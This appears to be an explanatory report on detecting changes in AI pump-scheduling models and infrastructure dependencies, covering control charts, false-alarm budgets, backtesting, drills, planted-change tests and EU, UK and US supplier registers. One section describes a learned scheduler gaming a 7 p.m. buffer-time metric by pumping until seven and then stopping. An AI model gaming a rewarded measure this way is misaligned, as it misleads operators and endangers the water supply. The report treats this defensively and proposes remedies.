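The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to update the inventories of their systems periodically and after every major change. They must also test their continuity plans at least yearly and after substantive changes to the systems behind critical functions. A water utility could adopt the same rules voluntarily.

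Triggers work only if somebody reports the event, and a supplier may change a model without telling the utility. If the model runs on the utility's own computer, a nightly checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) will reveal any replacement. If the supplier hosts the model, the utility can send it the same 50 recorded situations every night and compare the answers with the previous night's. Some models' answers vary a little from run to run, so the utility first needs to measure the normal variation. This test would miss a change that affects only situations outside the 50.

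### Control charts

A control chart plots readings in time order, with a centre line at the usual level and an alarm limit on either side. The simplest version puts the limits three standard deviations from the centre. If nothing has changed and the readings are normally distributed, it gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. But it uses only one reading at a time, so a small, lasting change can go unnoticed for a long time.

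The cumulative-sum chart, which the utility used earlier for transfer entropy, adds up small departures instead. Shorter buffer times are the worry here, so the sum has to climb when readings fall:

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{\mu - x_t}{\sigma} - 0.5\right)$$

The utility plots the weekly average of its 7 p.m. buffer time. The usual level μ is 4.0 hours, the standard deviation σ is 0.2, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes 5.

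| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer time (hours) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

In week 5, for example, the reading is 1.5 standard deviations low, so the sum rises by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The alarm comes in week 9. None of these readings would reach the simple chart's lower limit of 3.4 hours. The cumulative sum also suggests when the change began. It was last zero in week 3, so the first place to look is the change log for week 4.

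The next table gives the average number of readings between a lasting change and the alarm.

| Size of change | Three-standard-deviation limits | Cumulative sum, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The simple chart is slightly faster only for large jumps. A utility can run both charts on the same readings, but will get a few more false alarms.

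Both charts need a good estimate of the usual level, μ. Estimating it from sixteen weeks of readings gives a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. If μ is too high by that much, the average time between false alarms on this cumulative-sum chart falls from about 18 years to under three. Seasonal changes are a bigger problem, because a chart that starts in March will raise an alarm every summer. It is better to plot the difference between each reading and the level expected at that temperature.

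Retraining can hide a gradual loss of buffer. Engineers reset μ after accepting a new version because the old level no longer applies. If every quarterly version shortens the buffer by 0.2 hours and the chart restarts each time, the chart may never raise an alarm. After two years, though, the buffer will have shrunk from 4.0 hours to 2.4, less than the 2.5 that the staff need to take over. The utility therefore needs a fixed minimum buffer, based on the drill, that no update can reset.

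### False alarms across 200 links

The calculations so far concern one link. Suppose a regional team checks 200 links every week, with a 5 percent chance of flagging a link that hasn't changed. If no link changes, the team will average 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a week, or 520 a year. If that chance is cut to 0.1 percent, it will average 0.2 a week, or about 10 a year.

If ten links change during the year and the tests detect eight, the looser threshold produces about 528 alarms, of which 1.5 percent are real. The stricter one produces about 18, of which 44 percent are real. At three hours per investigation, the looser threshold would occupy an engineer for most of a working year and the stricter one for about a week and a half. I expect an engineer with the larger workload would stop reading the alarms within a few months.

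Reaching the stricter threshold with the same chance of success takes about 2.2 times as much data, so the 17 days needed earlier to detect a halving of the pumps' error rate become about 38. With cumulative sums, a stricter threshold increases detection time proportionally less. Across 200 weekly charts like the one above, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 reduces false alarms from about 11 a year to about four, while the average delay in detecting a change of one standard deviation grows only from 10 weeks to 12.

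Links differ in importance, so they don't all need the same threshold. The team could set a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check for the 20 links whose loss would cut off a town within hours, and 0.1 percent for the other 180. Each group would then produce roughly ten false alarms a year.

False alarms also occur in clusters, because the links share weather, meters and software. If 40 links trigger alarms in the same week, the team should first look for one shared cause, such as a heatwave, a meter clock that lost an hour or an update installed at every site on the same night, rather than investigate each link separately.

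### Why waiting for failures is too slow

On a grid the size of Bonneville's, detecting a modest rise in the propagation rate takes about nine years of outage records. A supplier that retrains its controller every three months would release 36 versions in that time. The test would compare the average of the first 18 versions with the average of the last 18, and one dangerous version would barely change either average.

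A response test compares two versions of a controller directly, before the new one controls anything. For a controller that changes every few months, deliberate tests are the only measure in the table that can keep up with the changes and still show how they affect a neighbouring system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, from a legal perspective, that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing risk when AI acts on its own. It mostly covers AI agents in finance, data protection and online platforms, but a pump scheduler raises the same difficulty whenever it acts faster than anyone reviews it.

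Outage records are worth keeping because they include situations that nobody thought to test. One outage can't change λ by a measurable amount, but a thorough investigation of it can reveal a dependency missing from the inventory.

### Checking the programme against past disruptions

Backtesting means applying a measure to the data that existed before a past disruption and comparing the prediction with what happened. Suppose a storm cut power to a region with 40 water and telecom sites. The team uses the inventory from the day before the storm to predict which sites would stop working within six hours.

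| | Stopped | Kept working |
|---|---|---|
| Team predicted that the site would stop | 9 | 3 |
| Team predicted that it would keep working | 6 | 22 |

The predictions were right for 31 of the 40 sites, or 78 percent. This is a modest improvement on predicting that no site would stop, which would have been right for 63 percent. The inventory identified nine of the 15 sites that stopped. The six it missed are the most useful result, because each indicates a wrong buffer time, a failed backup or a missing link.

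Backtesting requires saved, dated copies of the inventory, so it is impossible if the database overwrites old entries. The team should check any corrections against a different storm, because adjusting the buffer times until they fit one storm doesn't show that they will fit the next. It should also include minor events, such as short power cuts that the backups handled, because without them it can't learn how often the inventory predicts trouble that doesn't occur.

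Many operators lack the records they need to investigate an incident. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Lee (2026) warns that too many can't work out what happened after an incident in their control systems, and that autonomous decision-making will make this harder. Lee reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 across the industry. Those figures come from a report by Dragos, the industrial security company Lee runs, and well-monitored organisations probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Even so, the advice to record operating data before an incident is sound. For the scheduler, that means saving its inputs, output and version number every time it sets the pumps.

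### Disconnection drills and planted changes

A planned disconnection tests the inventory against the system as it is now. The team writes down its prediction, disconnects one supplier for a limited time under agreed conditions for stopping, and compares the result with the prediction. The test doesn't need to drain the tank. Suppose the pumps stop for two hours at night, when the town's meters show it using 100 cubic metres an hour. The tank should lose 200 cubic metres, but it loses 260. About 30 cubic metres an hour are therefore leaving the tank unmetered, perhaps through a leak. If the same loss continues in the evening, when the town uses 200 cubic metres an hour, a full tank of 1,800 cubic metres lasts 7.8 hours (1,800 ÷ 230) instead of nine.

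The DORA regulation requires all but the smallest financial firms to include switching to backup systems in their continuity tests. Firms that supervisors select must also undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. These exercises test whether a firm can recover. If a firm also wrote down in advance how long it expected each function to last, it could use the same exercises to check its measurements at almost no extra cost.

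Blind insertion tests the people and charts used for monitoring. Somebody outside the team plants known changes in a copy of the data, or in a test copy of the system, without telling the team when or where. For the scheduler, a planted change might delay the recorded response to the price by 30 minutes or reduce the tank level by a tenth. Another might replace the new model's output with the previous version's. Some weeks should contain no planted change, so that the team can't pass by reporting a change every week.

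If the team finds 14 of 20 planted changes, its detection rate is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 percent. Knowing which changes the team missed is often more useful than knowing the rate. For example, if it finds every fault in the tank level but none in the timing of the pumps, it can add a chart of pump timing.

The planted data must never reach the screens operators use to run the pumps, and one named person must be able to open the sealed list immediately if a real emergency starts. Because planted data bypasses the meters, a team can score well in these trials even while a stuck sensor sends its charts the same reading every day.

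### When people are judged by the measure

A measure that predicts trouble well can stop doing so once bonuses or licences depend on it. If the regulator requires four hours of buffer time at 7 p.m., a supplier could retrain the scheduler to pump hard until seven and then stop for two hours. The tank would hold its 800 usable cubic metres at seven but only 400 at nine, enough for two hours, and charts of the 7 p.m. reading would not show the drop. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a learned model penalised for low 7 p.m. readings will tend to find the easiest way to avoid them.

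The remedy in this case is to record the daily minimum, whenever it occurs. More generally, the utility can take some readings at random times, withhold some test cases from the supplier, and compare the rewarded measure with an unrewarded one. If the rewarded measure improves for a year while the other stays the same, the utility should investigate why.

Penalties also discourage reporting. The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive partly addresses this by providing that notifying an authority of an incident must not increase a company's liability. A utility could apply the same principle internally by judging managers on whether they investigated alarms and ran their drills, without penalizing them for what the drills found. Managers could still game this by running easy drills, but these would at least leave a record for inspectors to read.

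### Who can see the data

A utility sees only its own side of each link. Regulators can see more, and recent laws in the EU and the UK have given them new records. The table compares these with the closest US arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the data | What it records | How often | AI model versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, DORA register | Financial firms | Technology contracts, the functions they support, reliance, subcontractors | At least yearly | No field |
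| EU, Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Critical entities in eight sectors | Dependence on and by other sectors, serious incidents | Assessment at least every four years, first notice of an incident within 24 hours | Not required |
| UK, critical third parties | Four technology providers | Resources and their interdependencies, test results | Map within 12 months, then regular updates; yearly scenario tests | Not specified |
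| UK, register of suppliers | Financial firms, from March 2027 | Important outside suppliers, how easily a firm could replace them | Yearly, and after significant changes | Not among the published fields |
| US, government site surveys | Owners who volunteer | Eight resources, backup, time before severe impact | When an owner agrees to a visit | No |
| US, transmission outage reports | Transmission companies | Line, start time, planned or automatic | Each outage | No |

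The DORA registers come closest to a dependency inventory. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out their templates. Each supplier has a rank (1 for a direct supplier, 2 for its subcontractor and so on), and firms must trace subcontractors that matter to critical functions. Firms also rate their reliance on each service on a four-level scale. "Material reliance" covers functions that would suffer significantly from a disruption lasting more than "a few minutes/few hours", so a firm whose buffer time fell from five hours to ten minutes could leave its entry unchanged. The recovery-time column is also easy to misread, because 1 means an hour or less and 0 means that the firm has set no target.

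Each supplier has a standard identification code, so supervisors can count how many firms rely on the same supplier, which directly measures common-mode exposure. National supervisors collect the registers annually and pass them to the European authorities, which use them to decide which suppliers to oversee directly, starting with 19 in November 2025, according to AFM's *Register of Information*. The authorities also receive reports of major incidents, and PayTechLaw's *Digital Resilience in Reality* cites their finding that third parties were behind almost a third of those in 2025. Supervisors could use these reports to backtest the registers by checking whether the firms that suffered most had declared heavy reliance on the supplier that failed.

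Comparing one year's registers with the next is risky for now. In a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 firms, only 6.5 percent of the registers passed all 116 quality checks, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* describes an extra quality review in 2026, with possible resubmission. A link that first appears in 2026 may therefore be a corrected omission rather than a new dependency. In Belgium, real changes can go unrecorded, because only a limited number of firms had to report in 2026 and they could just confirm that nothing had changed, as FSMA's *DORA Register of Information on third-party ICT service providers* explains.

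The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers physical infrastructure, including energy, transport and drinking water. It requires each company to assess its dependence on other sectors and their dependence on it. But banks, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure are exempt from this duty. If a water utility's scheduler ran in a data centre, the utility would have to consider that dependence, but the data centre wouldn't have to record which utilities depend on it.

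EU countries had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. A company that received its notice a month later has until mid-May 2027 to finish its first assessment, so few of these assessments are likely to exist in December 2026. DLA Piper's *CER Directive enters a new phase as "critical entity" designation deadline arrives* (2026) describes the pace as uneven. In May the European Commission took seven countries to court for failing to write the directive into national law, according to Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER* (2026). The Commission will mostly receive summaries, such as the number of critical entities in each sector, the outcomes of each country's own risk assessment, and a report on incidents every two years from 2028. It is notified of an individual incident if six or more countries could be significantly affected. Assessments are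 required only every four years, so a controller that the supplier retrains quarterly would go through 16 versions between them.

**The UK regime** oversees the suppliers themselves. Since 13 July 2026, the Bank of England and two financial regulators have overseen the cloud and technology services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). The Treasury can add other suppliers. Under FCA's *CTPS 4.7 Requirement 6*, each provider must map the people, assets and technology behind its services, and the interdependencies between them, within 12 months, so the first maps are due by July 2027. According to A-Team Insight, the providers must also run scenario tests every year and incident exercises every two years with a sample of their financial customers, and share the results with them. The oversight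 covers only services to the financial sector, so a water utility whose scheduler runs on the same cloud does not receive these results.

UK financial firms will have to keep their own registers from 18 March 2027, according to Linklaters. The FCA's *PS26/2* also requires them to notify it of significant changes to important supplier arrangements. The effect of this requirement will depend largely on whether a retrained model counts as a significant change.

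In the United States, transmission companies' outage reports are far more regular than the voluntary site surveys, but they cover only the power sector and omit the outages' effects on water and telephone service.

All these arrangements record a new contract more reliably than a new model supplied under an existing contract. DORA requires firms to record and test changes to their own systems, so a bank's internal change log may contain the version history its register lacks. But a firm can't log a change its supplier hasn't disclosed. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer, the company that adapts the model and the final user each know only part of how an AI system works, and that commercial confidentiality often keeps them from sharing what they know.

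It would be useful for any of these registers to include the model's version, the date it went live, and the date and result of its last response test. The DORA templates already allow firms to add their own information. A utility that wants the same record can require it in its next supply contract, along with notice from the supplier before every retraining.
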